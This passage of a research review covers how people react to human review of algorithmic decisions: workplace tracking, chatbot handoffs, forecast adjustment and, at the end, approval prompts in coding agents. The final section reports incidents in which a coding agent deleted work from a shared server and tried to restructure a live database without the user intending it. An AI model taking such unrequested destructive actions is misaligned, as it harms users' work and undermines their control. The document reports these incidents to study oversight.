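The MTurk experiment fits the explanation less well, because the staff considered the algorithm's decisions case by case, which sounds more like an advisory arrangement than like watching. One could answer that their power was still unclear, since the description never said whether they could overturn a decision. Nagtegaal's study also fits poorly, since her managers decided with advice and the benefit still depended on the task and on how she presented the options.

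The studies also differ in setting. A human safeguard may matter more in public enforcement than in lending, because a property owner can't switch city governments the way a refused borrower can try another bank. Yurrita and colleagues expect the benefit of an official to carry over to other settings if the official's role is equally meaningful, but they tested only one setting. A public setting doesn't guarantee a large gain, since light review added little in the American vignettes.

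Outcome favourability, the tendency to call a process fair when it gives the result one wanted, strongly influenced the MTurk workers and may have distracted them from everything else in the description. It cannot explain why the rental and loan experiments had conflicting results, because both were about unwelcome decisions affecting somebody else.

Sample size is an even weaker explanation, since both experiments that found no effect were larger than the one that found a large effect. The loan experiment was also sensitive enough to detect that explanations and a right to appeal made the process seem fairer. However, the experiments could have missed a small effect. The MTurk results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.13 points to a gain of about 0.31, so involving staff could have helped slightly.

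Participants in the three experiments did not see the options side by side, so this cannot explain why the results differed. The lack of comparison may still have hidden the value of lighter review. Someone who reads about a single bank has no reason to notice that another bank's staff check more cases, and Yurrita and colleagues think this may have weakened the effect of oversight in the loan experiment. Nagtegaal's result for complex tasks shows that such comparisons can matter.

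A simpler possibility is that participants in the rental experiment paid more attention to the official. They saw the official's place in a diagram and answered 17 questions about the decision-maker before rating fairness. Participants on MTurk read about the staff in one sentence of a description that also covered who built the algorithm, how it worked and how much the company published about it. Together, these details explained less than 1% of the variation in fairness ratings, and Wang and colleagues suspect that participants didn't believe them or see why they mattered.

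None of these experiments changed only the human's role while keeping the case the same. The Swiss survey came closer, and its respondents chose a human advised by AI more often than an AI checked by a human. That supports the view that people value a human who decides more than one who supervises. It doesn't show how much of the 1.25-point gain in the rental experiment came from the official's role.

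## Being tracked at work by an algorithm or by a person

In the studies of bank loans, MTurk qualifications and holiday rentals, adding a person to an automated procedure either raised its fairness ratings or left them much the same. But many people would rather have no person involved when they are tracked at work. Some employers use badges, watches or software to record what staff do all day, and either an algorithm or a human analyst can turn the recordings into feedback.

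*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) compared tracking by an algorithm with tracking by a person in five experiments with 3,499 participants. The results are the clearest evidence that a human presence can itself be unwelcome. However, they cover only part of what a reviewer does, because the analyst in these experiments looked at people's data and sent them feedback but did not check automated decisions and could not overturn them.

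### Choosing who sees the data

The first experiment involved 117 students at a university on the US West Coast. They read that a start-up wanted to try out an app that tracks people during standardised tests and texts them advice. The app recorded how long they spent on each question, how often they left the test screen and how they ranked against other users. In one version an algorithm analysed the data and sent the feedback, and in the other an analyst at the company did. Both versions were described as raising performance by 65%, so that neither looked more useful.

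The students picked a version for a test they would take in a laboratory later that week, and 79.4% chose the algorithm. The start-up was invented, but the students believed their choice would count. After the test, 36.4% of those who thought a person was involved wrote about feeling judged, compared with 17% of those who thought only an algorithm was tracking them. This second result is tentative because only 91 students gave written answers.

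In the second experiment, 215 MBA students compared two job offers with the same pay, benefits, industry and city. Both companies made staff wear a badge that measured time at their desks, face-to-face contact and how much they spoke in meetings. At one company, no person monitored the badge, and a computer sent each employee an automated report. At the other, a human resources analyst studied the data and wrote the report. The students rated their likelihood of accepting the job with automated tracking at 3.54 out of 7, and the job with the analyst at 2.66. Both ratings were below the scale's midpoint of 4.

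| Experiment | Participants | What they rated (1 to 7) | Algorithm only | Human analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 students | Willingness to use a test-taking app | 5.10 | 3.81 |
| 2 | 215 MBA students | Likelihood of accepting a job | 3.54 | 2.66 |
| 3 | 1,101 employed adults | Acceptance of a smart badge | 3.10 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 1,063 adults | Expected motivation at work | 4.91 | 4.73 (outsider), 4.64 (colleague) |
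| 5 | 1,003 adults | Acceptance of a smartwatch | 3.81 | 3.30 |

In the first two experiments, each participant saw both options, and the gaps were 1.29 and 0.88 points. In the third and fifth, each participant read about only one kind of tracking, and the gaps were smaller, at 0.40 and 0.51 points. Seeing the options side by side probably draws attention to the analyst. Most new employees hear about only one system, so they may react less strongly than the students who chose between two apps.

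### From fear of judgment to acceptance

Raveendhran and Fast argue that people prefer being tracked by an algorithm because they worry less about being judged. When a person is watching, workers know the observer may think badly of them, so they start to behave as they think the observer would like. This feels like outside pressure. They lose some of their sense of autonomy, the feeling that their actions are their own, and become less willing to accept the tracking. If they believe that only an algorithm sees the data, they can treat the feedback as information.

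The MBA students' ratings fit each step. They expected to worry less about what others thought of them at the company with the algorithm (3.95 against 4.70) and to have more autonomy there (2.71 against 2.29).

The researchers then used a mediation analysis with two intermediate steps, fear of judgment and autonomy. If the algorithm reduces fear of judgment by *a* points, each point less fear adds *d* points of autonomy, and each point of autonomy adds *b* points of willingness to take the job, then the full chain contributes *a* × *d* × *b* points. This came to 0.11 of the 0.88-point gap between the jobs, or about an eighth. Another 0.32 points came through fear of judgment alone, 0.15 through autonomy alone, and the remaining 0.30 through neither.

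Fear of judgment therefore played a part in about half of the gap, mostly without a measured change in autonomy. As with the fairness studies, cause and effect are uncertain, because someone who dislikes the idea of an analyst for any reason may also report more worry and less freedom.

### Testing other explanations

People might avoid the analyst because they take human involvement as a sign that the company will act on the data. In the third experiment, half of the 1,101 participants read that the company would use the badge data only to give them feedback for their development, and the other half read that it would use the data for business and personnel decisions. Acceptance was lower when the data would be used for decisions, but in both cases it was higher with the algorithm than with the analyst. The averages were 3.28 for the algorithm and 2.81 for the analyst when the data was only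 for feedback, and 2.91 and 2.59 when it was for decisions.

This part of the design has a weakness. Participants in the algorithm group read that no humans would view the data, yet half of them also read that the company would base personnel decisions on it. They may have wondered who would make those decisions.

The fourth experiment compared the algorithm with two different people. If people fear judgment, they should mind a colleague in human resources more than an analyst at the firm that made the badge, who has no connection to their workplace. The differences went in this direction but were small. Among participants who disliked their situation, the intention to quit averaged 3.96 with the algorithm, 4.29 with the outside analyst and 4.63 with the colleague. Only the difference between the algorithm and the colleague was clearly larger than chance would produce.

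The fifth experiment tested whether people object to an analyst only when the tracking is unrelated to their work, and whether they prefer an algorithm because they expect better feedback from it. Participants imagined working in an airline's call centre, where they could choose to wear a smartwatch. It tracked either their calls or their health. They preferred the algorithm by about the same margin in both cases, and expected feedback of similar quality from the algorithm and the analyst.

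They did, however, expect the algorithm's feedback to be more trustworthy and objective (4.56 against 4.20), and this belief explained part of the preference. Fear of judgment still explained part of it after the researchers allowed for differences in trust. But participants who expected only an algorithm to track them also expected to feel judged, rating this at 5.27 out of 7, compared with 5.81 for those who expected an analyst.

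### A job without tracking

People preferred not to be tracked at all. When Raveendhran and Fast repeated the job-offer experiment with a third company that did no monitoring, participants liked its offer best. In the fourth experiment, 82.4% of participants liked their situation at the company when there was no monitoring, compared with 47.4% when an algorithm tracked them and about 41% when a person did. Ending algorithmic tracking therefore raised the share by 35 percentage points, compared with six or seven for replacing a person with an algorithm.

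An employer could misuse employees' preference for being tracked by algorithms. Staff who believe nobody is watching may agree to tracking they would otherwise refuse, even though the company still holds the data and can look at it later. Raveendhran and Fast recommend that organisations consider full automation to reduce fear of judgment, but also warn employees to think about the long-term risks of surveillance before accepting it.

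The experiments also measured reactions only to a description or a single session. Over time, people may get used to any form of tracking and stop noticing whether a person or an algorithm is doing it. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that skilled employees may want a person to watch them because a person's praise does more for their reputation.

The results are less informative about decisions with serious consequences. An employee who receives advice on how much to talk in meetings has little to gain from a second opinion, but one who loses a promotion because of the same data may want a person to hear their side. Raveendhran and Fast cite research by Newman, Fast and Harmon suggesting that people can find evaluation by an algorithm unfair because it seems to reduce them to numbers. An employee could therefore prefer an algorithm for daily feedback and a human for the decision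 about promotion.

### When people want a coach

The preference for an algorithm can also reverse when a person has something useful to offer. In *When and why consumers prefer human-free behavior tracking products*, Raveendhran and Fast (2024) ran four further studies with 2,601 American adults, who rated products they might buy to track themselves. In three of the studies, on a sleep tracker and two fitness watches, participants rated the product 0.59 to 0.77 points more desirable on a seven-point scale when an algorithm analysed the data than when a human analyst did.

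In the fourth study, participants imagined using a tracker while learning to dance. Those who wanted to lose weight preferred the algorithm to an expert dance coach (4.39 against 3.84). Those training to impress the judges of a televised competition preferred the coach (5.06 against 4.07). The coach was equally expert in both cases, and a follow-up test found no difference in how useful people thought the coach's knowledge would be. Raveendhran and Fast suggest that someone about to perform in public cares less about being judged by a coach now than about getting advice that could prevent a public failure later.

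Fear of judgment also appears to be a smaller part of the explanation in these studies. It accounted for a little over a quarter of the preference for the automated sleep tracker and less than a fifth for the first fitness watch. For the second watch, it had no significant effect overall. An exploratory analysis found an effect among women but not men, which needs a separate test. People who were satisfied with their fitness cared less about who saw their data, which is consistent with embarrassment being part of the problem.

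### Talking to an automated interviewer

Fear of judgment could do more harm in a medical interview, where patients may hide symptoms or habits that a doctor needs to know about. For *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 people through Craigslist to talk to a virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen who asked about their sleep, mood and past. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer, and others that a colleague in another room was watching and listening and would choose what the interviewer said.

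In both groups, a person controlled some of the interviews and software ran the rest, regardless of what participants had been told. This let the researchers separate the effect of believing that somebody was listening from the effect of the conversation itself.

Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of negative evaluation than those who believed a person was in control (an average score of 16.5 against 18.6), and less effort to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a person was really in control made no difference to either score. One participant who had heard about the listener complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

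These scores come from questionnaires and do not measure how much people revealed. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014) describes a journal article by Gale Lucas and the same colleagues that adds evidence from video recordings. Participants' faces showed more intense signs of sadness when they thought no person was present.

A serious weakness of the evidence is that Gratch and colleagues excluded 94 of the 239 participants before their main analysis, mostly because they answered wrongly when asked who had controlled the interviewer. If the people who doubted what they were told differed from those who believed it, the two remaining groups may no longer be comparable. The difference in impression management was also only just statistically significant.

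The preference may also depend on how sensitive the topic is. Raveendhran and Fast describe a study by Pickard and colleagues in which people preferred human interviewers for less sensitive topics and virtual ones for more sensitive ones.

The calculation of net gain treats the system's error rate as fixed, but human review can raise it. If a patient hides heavy drinking because a nurse will read the answers, the system has worse information and makes more errors. The nurse may not catch them, because the nurse has the same incomplete answers.

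People may be more candid with a reviewer who reads their file the next day than with one who listens live. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey method in which an interviewer asks a question and the respondent seals a written answer in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way even though they know somebody will eventually read what they wrote. However, none of these studies compared live review with later review.

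### A person behind the chatbot

Customer service is a closer match to human review. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment with 8,966 customers of a telecommunications company over two weeks in February 2019. Customers typed questions to a chatbot that the company described as automated. When the software had low confidence in its interpretation of a message, it passed the message to an employee, who could approve the suggested reply, edit it or write a new one. Employees stepped in during 60.8% of the chats. Before the experiment, the company had never told customers that employees were involved.

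The researchers varied whether customers knew about the employees. Some read in the opening message that if the chatbot had no answer, "my human colleague will read your message". Some saw a similar notice when an employee took over. Others saw both notices or neither.

| | No notice | Opening notice | Notice at takeover | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per customer message | 7.12 | 8.75 | 7.21 | 8.90 |
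| Employee replies per chat | 0.74 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| Employee minutes per chat | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

Customers who knew about the employees wrote longer messages in fuller sentences. The software interpreted these less accurately, so it passed more of them on to the employees. Gnewuch and colleagues estimate that the extra work raised the cost of human involvement by 38% to 70%. The customers did not measurably benefit, since their problems were solved about as often with the notices as without them.

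This effect may be smaller today. The 2019 chatbot matched each message to a fixed list of requests and worked best with a few keywords. Current language models handle full sentences much better, so politeness should create less work for employees.

To find out why customers wrote differently, the researchers repeated the experiment online with 288 people who complained to a chatbot about a phone bill. No employee took part, but some participants read a notice saying that one might. Concern about making a good impression averaged 2.74 out of 7 without a notice and between 3.5 and 3.7 with one. This concern explained roughly a third of the change in writing style. Some of the rest may come from the ordinary habit of choosing words to suit the reader.

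People can feel self-conscious about being watched by an employee and still want the employee there, particularly when the employee can solve their problem. In the field experiment, customers who read the opening notice were more likely to ask for an employee, although 96.7% of all chats contained no such request. Their messages were also slightly more negative in tone, perhaps because they were frustrated to be talking to a chatbot when they knew a person was available. In the online experiment, most participants said they wanted to know about human involvement, and participants said they would feel fooled if a company hid it from them.

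### Staff who listen to recordings

A person may object to a stranger seeing their data even if they don't care what the stranger thinks of them, because they want privacy, or control over who knows what. The property owners in the holiday-rental interviews worried about where the city got its data, but with an unseen listener, the concern is who has access to the data.

Voice assistants learn to recognise speech partly from recordings that people have transcribed and labelled. In *Beyond Privacy Concerns*, Brown (2023) showed 499 participants different versions of a company's privacy policy and asked whether they would share voice data to train its software. Participants' perception that humans were involved in the training, which Brown calls "perceived human involvement", affected their privacy concerns, and those concerns in turn affected their willingness to share. Their default trust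 in the company and how prominently the policy presented the information also mattered.

The participants were responding to a scenario, and Brown notes that people's behaviour does not always match the privacy concerns they report (the "privacy paradox"). A real dispute over such recordings began in 2019, when reports that Amazon staff were listening to what people said to Alexa, the company's voice assistant, drew a quick and largely hostile public reaction. According to the technology site Verdict, Amazon acknowledged that employees and contractors in countries including Romania, India, Costa Rica and the United States each evaluated as many as 1,000 recorded requests in a nine-hour shift, or about one every half minute. Their notes helped the software interpret later requests, which Amazon said would give users a better experience.

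Fear of judgment explains this reaction less well than it explains dislike of a human resources analyst, because the listeners were strangers whom users would never meet. People may have objected as much to the concealment as to the listening. Those who had thought they were talking only to a machine learned otherwise from the news, a situation much like the one in which the online participants said they would feel fooled. Public complaints also do not show how many people stopped using Alexa.

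The Alexa workers labelled recordings after Alexa had responded, so they could not correct a mistake for the person who had spoken. They were therefore not reviewers in the sense used here. The speaker lost some privacy, and any benefit went to future users. A customer whose message goes to a telephone company's employee also loses some privacy, but may get an answer in return. Someone could reasonably resent the first arrangement and accept the second.

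In VentureBeat's *Why companies like Amazon manually review voice data*, a specialist named Varia argues that it is "increasingly somewhat feasible" to train software without anybody listening to the recordings, using methods such as homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data that remains encrypted. These methods would not work for a reviewer, who has to read a refused claim to judge whether the refusal was right. An organisation can still remove the claimant's name from the file, or give the file to somebody outside the claimant's workplace. The badge experiment suggests that people would mind an outsider slightly less than a colleague, but participants still preferred that no person saw their data.

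## Adjusting an algorithm's forecasts of test scores

The analysts and listeners in the tracking studies were outsiders looking at other people's data. When the system's user is also the reviewer, review gives the user control over the result. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment that measured how this control affects both uptake and accuracy. The experiment took place in autumn 2021 with 292 people, mostly students, from a subject pool shared by two Zurich universities.

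Participants forecast the percentile ranks that 20 American high-school students had achieved in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as family socio-economic status, favourite subject and number of friends not going to college. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to 15 Swiss francs.

Before each block of five profiles, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from a person who had done the same task earlier on MTurk. The researchers told them that both sources' estimates were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected human estimates that were always within 2 percentiles of the model's. Since the estimates were almost the same, anyone who preferred one source was reacting to whether it was a person or a model.

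The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to full delegation, in which the estimate automatically became their forecast. The other 184, acting as the human in the loop, saw the estimate already filled in and could change it by any amount before submitting it. No participant learned during the experiment how accurate any forecast had been.

Under full delegation, participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When participants could adjust the estimates, the share was 7 percentage points higher, mainly because more people chose the algorithm in all four blocks. Those who could adjust the estimates were also more confident in the forecasts they submitted, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41.

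The result shows that being able to adjust the forecasts made an algorithm more attractive relative to a person. This is a weaker finding than showing that people demand review, because participants could not choose whether to have that ability. The human estimates also became adjustable, so some of the appeal of control may have cancelled out in the comparison.

### How little control is enough

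Sele and Chugunova took their forecasting task from Dietvorst and colleagues, whose 2016 experiments on adjustable forecasts offered a different choice. Participants in those experiments chose whether their bonus would depend on a model's forecasts or on their own unaided ones, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

In the first experiment, with 288 people in a university laboratory, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. Another group could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely, and 73% chose it.

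The second experiment, with 816 people on MTurk, tested how small the permitted adjustment could be before the effect disappeared. The effect persisted at all three limits. When participants could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% chose the model. The share was also 71% with a limit of 5 percentiles, and 68% with a limit of 2.

| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | Chose a fixed algorithm | Chose an adjustable one |
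|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory | Own forecast | 32% | 73–76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, MTurk | Own forecast | 47% | 68–71% |
| Bohlen and colleagues, bike rentals | Own forecast | 51% | 74% |
| Sele and Chugunova | Another person's estimate | 66% | 73% |

A change of 2 percentiles can do little to correct a forecast that misses by 17.5, so people probably wanted it for some reason other than fixing errors. Those allowed this change moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but care little about how much they get. They did not test allowances below 2 percentiles, where the effect might fade.

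People also want control over forecasts made by other people. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of a model's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose them from 21% to 41% for the person's forecasts and from 46% to 69% for the model's.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) replicated the effect on uptake with a different task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They asked 280 people to forecast hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day. When people could change the model's forecasts by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% when they could not change them.

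Bohlen and colleagues also showed half the participants charts of how the model used each piece of information. The charts had little effect on uptake, which was 63.9% with them and 60.2% without. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and participants saw the charts before they knew they would have to choose. Still, being able to intervene clearly mattered more to participants than an explanation.

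The most direct evidence that people want to review an algorithm's forecasts comes from the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues. In it, 818 people made two rounds of forecasts, and the researchers decided who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round. People who could adjust them were more satisfied with the process than people who could not, and they were equally satisfied whether or not their changes were limited.

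Participants then learned their average error and chose a method for the second round. Between 51% and 74% of each group chose to adjust the model's forecasts rather than use the model unchanged or rely on themselves alone. Of those who had already adjusted forecasts, 30% were willing to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unchanged in the first round. Being able to adjust the forecasts at first seems to have made people more willing to accept them unchanged later. Another possible reason is that people who had been forced to use the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how hard the task was.

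### Why the adjustments made forecasts worse

In the Zurich experiment, forecasts missed by 17.4 percentiles on average under full delegation and by 18.0 when participants could adjust them. This 0.6-percentile increase in error is small and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so the increase did not come from approving everything without thinking. The average change was 6.9 percentiles, counting unchanged estimates as zero.

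A reviewer who makes many small mistakes could still be useful for catching an algorithm's largest errors. Sele and Chugunova tested this by looking separately at the least accurate quarter of the estimates, which were at least 26 percentiles off. Participants changed these slightly less often than the more accurate estimates (60% compared with 64%). When they did make a change, it was also smaller, averaging 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3.

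The same thing happened whether the estimate came from an algorithm or a person. Participants were about equally likely to change either estimate, but they changed the algorithm's by less. Sele and Chugunova interpret these smaller changes as automation bias. The researchers gave participants the source they had not chosen 40% of the time, and participants did no better with the source they had chosen.

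The main reason for the failure is probably that the reviewers had no way to recognise a large error. They saw the same nine facts that the model used. If a student with a promising profile did badly because of illness on the day of the test, nothing in the profile would distinguish the model's forecast for that student from an accurate one.

Adjusting estimates in these conditions makes them less accurate on average. Let *d* be the true score minus the estimate, and *a* the reviewer's adjustment, which is positive when it raises the estimate. The squared error after the change is (*d* − *a*)², or *d*² − 2*da* + *a*². If the adjustments are unrelated to the errors, the middle term averages out to zero, and the average squared error rises by the average of *a*². For example, random changes of 7 percentiles to estimates that are all 20 percentiles off would raise the root-mean-square error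 from 20 to about 21.2. Random changes add little error when the original errors are much larger, which fits the small loss in Zurich.

This explains why the reviewers did not find the large errors, but not why they changed estimates with large errors less often than those with small ones. One reason may be that they were less likely to change very high or very low estimates. An extreme estimate usually reflects a profile in which most of the facts point the same way, so the reviewer is likely to agree with it. It can also be further off if the student is an exception. Sele and Chugunova did not test this explanation.

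Reviewers may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the model has lowered a student's forecast from 50 to 40 because few of the student's friends plan to go to college. A reviewer who notices the same fact without realising that the model has already used it may take off another 5 points. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this "correlation neglect", meaning that people treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what they know even when both rest on the same evidence.

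In their mathematical model, the benefit of AI assistance is the value of the information it adds minus the loss from using that information badly. If most of the AI's information duplicates the person's, someone who counts the shared information twice should not work with the AI. It is then best for the person to decide alone while the AI is weak, and for the AI to decide alone once it is strong. This is a theoretical result, and the Zurich data do not show how often participants counted a fact twice.

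Overconfidence is another likely cause. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people who checked facts with AI predictions gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information and less because they distrusted the AI. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* offers a related hypothesis, that people always give their own prediction the same weight when they average it with the algorithm's, whether or not they know something useful. They would then change the algorithm's good forecasts as well as its bad ones.

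Paying reviewers for accuracy may not solve the problem. The Zurich participants had a bonus at stake, and Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found that a bonus made no meaningful difference when people checked AI suggestions for errors. However, people made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value as well as flag the mistake. Reviewers who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation.

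### When more use makes up for worse forecasts

Dietvorst and colleagues found that the option to adjust the algorithm's forecasts improved accuracy, while Sele and Chugunova found that it reduced accuracy. The results differed because people who turned the algorithm down had different alternatives. In the earlier experiments, they used their own forecasts, which were much less accurate than the algorithm's. In Sele and Chugunova's Zurich experiment, they received another person's estimate, which was as accurate as the algorithm's. Getting more people to use the algorithm therefore could not improve accuracy in Zurich, and their adjustments reduced it.

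In the second round of the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who made their own forecasts were off by 24.50 percentiles on average, and people who used the model unchanged were off by 18.20. Those who adjusted the model without a limit were off by 20.25, and those who could move it by at most 10 percentiles were off by 17.90. The limited adjustments did not reliably improve on the model alone, but they did no measurable harm. Participants chose their own method, so differences in skill may explain part of the gaps.

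Suppose that letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts raises the share who use it from *u*₀ to *u*₁, that unaided forecasts miss by *g* percentiles more than the algorithm's, and that adjusting adds *a* percentiles of error. Allowing adjustments then reduces the average error only if *a* is less than *g*(*u*₁ − *u*₀)/*u*₁.

In the MTurk experiments, uptake rose from 47% to about 70%, and unaided forecasts were 6.3 percentiles worse than the model's. Adjusting could therefore add about 2.1 percentiles of error before it cancelled the benefit of higher uptake, and unlimited adjustment added about that much. If uptake rises only from 66% to 73%, as in Zurich, and unaided forecasts are again 6.3 percentiles worse, adjusting can add only about 0.6 percentiles, which is the loss that Sele and Chugunova measured. These estimates are rough and combine different samples, but they suggest that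 free adjustment is worth allowing mainly where many people would otherwise refuse a much better algorithm.

The bike-rental experiment supports the same conclusion. People who could not change the model's forecasts missed by 128 bikes on average, because so many of them used their own forecasts instead. Those who could change the model's forecasts freely missed by 100. The model's own average error was about 80, so free adjustment probably still made its forecasts worse. Still, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had seen its predictions.

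If an organisation can require staff to use an algorithm, letting them adjust its forecasts will not make them use it more. It may still create goodwill, since people in the third experiment were less satisfied when they had to use the model unchanged. Allowing only small adjustments could provide most of that goodwill with little loss of accuracy.

### Judging before or after seeing the output

The Zurich reviewers saw the estimate before forming their own view, which may have pulled their forecasts towards it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people catch more errors if they judge a case before seeing the AI's assessment. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. An invented AI system also assessed each case. It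 was right in the first two and wrong in the last, where it contradicted the witness statements.

One group gave their own judgment, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it. The other group confirmed or changed the assessment first and gave their own judgment afterwards. A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, used nine cases, and the assessment was wrong in three of them.

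| Correct when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| First experiment, confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Second experiment, confirming or changing it correctly in all three cases | 31.3% | 29.5% |

People who had not yet seen the wrong assessment judged far more accurately than people who had, but they lost much of this advantage once they saw it. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right at the start and only 32 at the end. The remaining differences between the groups, in the second and third rows of the table, are small enough to be due to chance.

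Few people fully accepted the AI's mistake. In the group that judged first, only 10 of the 74 ended up agreeing with the AI, and 32 settled on "medium". Those 32 seem to have taken the AI's opinion as a reason for doubt and compromised, even though the statements pointed clearly to innocence or guilt.

Seeing the AI's judgment first can also help when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 63.2% of the people who saw it first judged both of the cases the AI got right correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged before seeing it. This difference disappeared in the second experiment, which had more cases and used a finer scale for people's own judgments. The best order may therefore depend on how often the AI is wrong, and Agudo and colleagues set theirs to be wrong a third of the time.

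They suggest letting a person decide first, using the AI as a second opinion, and having somebody else settle disagreements. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, evaluated a similar arrangement. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers calculated how well this arrangement would have performed on ten existing datasets, which contain more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest.

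Separate judgments were 4.45 percentage points more accurate than decisions by people who had received AI advice. When people disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person chose the AI's answer 71% of the time. The second person rejected bad advice less often, 47% of the time compared with 80% for people defending their own first answer. Separate judgments were still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

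The method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it works badly where people are hardly better than chance. It also takes the final decision away from the first reviewer whenever the AI disagrees. People valued being able to adjust a forecast by even 2 percentiles, so they may like this method less than ordinary advice, though Berger and colleagues did not measure how anyone felt about it.

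### Students, experts and missing information

The Zurich participants were 24 years old on average, and 62% studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They rated their attitude to algorithms at 67 out of 100, so other people might choose the algorithm less often. But general enthusiasm for automated decisions does not explain why 66% chose the algorithm under delegation, because participants also wanted frequent human monitoring. When Sele and Chugunova asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), the average answer was 75.3, and more than 30% answered 100.

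Participants gave these answers without knowing that their adjustments had made the forecasts worse. Some might have changed their minds if they had known. Others might accept a slightly less accurate decision in return for human oversight. The experiment's results cannot distinguish these two groups.

The accuracy result depends more on the task than on the sample. Participants in Switzerland judged American teenagers from a few facts, some of which the researchers had to explain. A teacher who knew the teenagers could add information that the model lacked, as reviewers in vending and lending sometimes can. Experts without such information might do worse than the participants, because experienced forecasters tend to give algorithms less weight than lay people do.

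Feedback might help reviewers learn when to leave an estimate alone, but many real decisions provide little of it. A college, for example, never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. A single score is probably not enough. In the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants learned their average error after the first round, but not which of their changes had helped. Those who then chose unlimited adjustment still did worse than those who left the model alone.

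In all of these forecasting experiments, the people who welcomed review were those who could adjust the forecasts, and the only money at risk was their own bonus. The students whose scores they forecast had no say and nothing to lose. In a real admissions office, an official would control the adjustments, and an applicant could lose a place because of an error the official introduced.

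## Approval prompts in coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents can refuse almost any step the software proposes. This gives them more control than the forecasters in Zurich and on MTurk, who liked being able to change an algorithm's output even slightly. But many programmers have stopped using that control, largely because they had to respond to approval prompts so often.

A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that does programming work by itself. The user describes a goal in ordinary words, such as fixing a fault in a payment page, and the agent reads the project's files, changes some of them, runs commands and tests the result. One widely used agent is Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode in which Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.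 The user is also the reviewer, and is a human in the loop in the strict sense because these actions wait for an answer.

The prompts exist because an agent can do damage before anyone reads its finished code. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave examples from the company's incident log. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted work from a shared server. In another, it tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, meaning the agent was trying to complete the task but took steps the user had not intended.

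For the user, every prompt is an interruption. The agent stands idle until the user returns to it, and the user has to leave whatever they were doing in the meantime. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time." He often runs three or four agents at once, so prompts from any of them can hold up his work. (The article is Anthropic's own marketing, so it features satisfied customers.)

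The prompts are also hard to answer well. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most show a raw command on a single line, with little explanation of what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses user reports, concludes that frequent and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything in advance. Those who keep answering may develop approval fatigue and stop reading what they approve.

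Coding agents help isolate interruption from the other reasons users resist review, because the user is the reviewer. No stranger reads their work or judges them, they have no reason to suspect the reviewer of prejudice, and they keep the final decision. If users still turn the prompts off, the interruptions are the most likely reason.

### From approving each action to stepping in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage data from February, shows that experienced Claude Code users chose full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, more often than newer users did. People with fewer than 50 sessions chose it in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 chose it in more than 40%.

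Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

That reading is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. The study covered only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Manual approval was also the default, and some newcomers may not have changed it yet.

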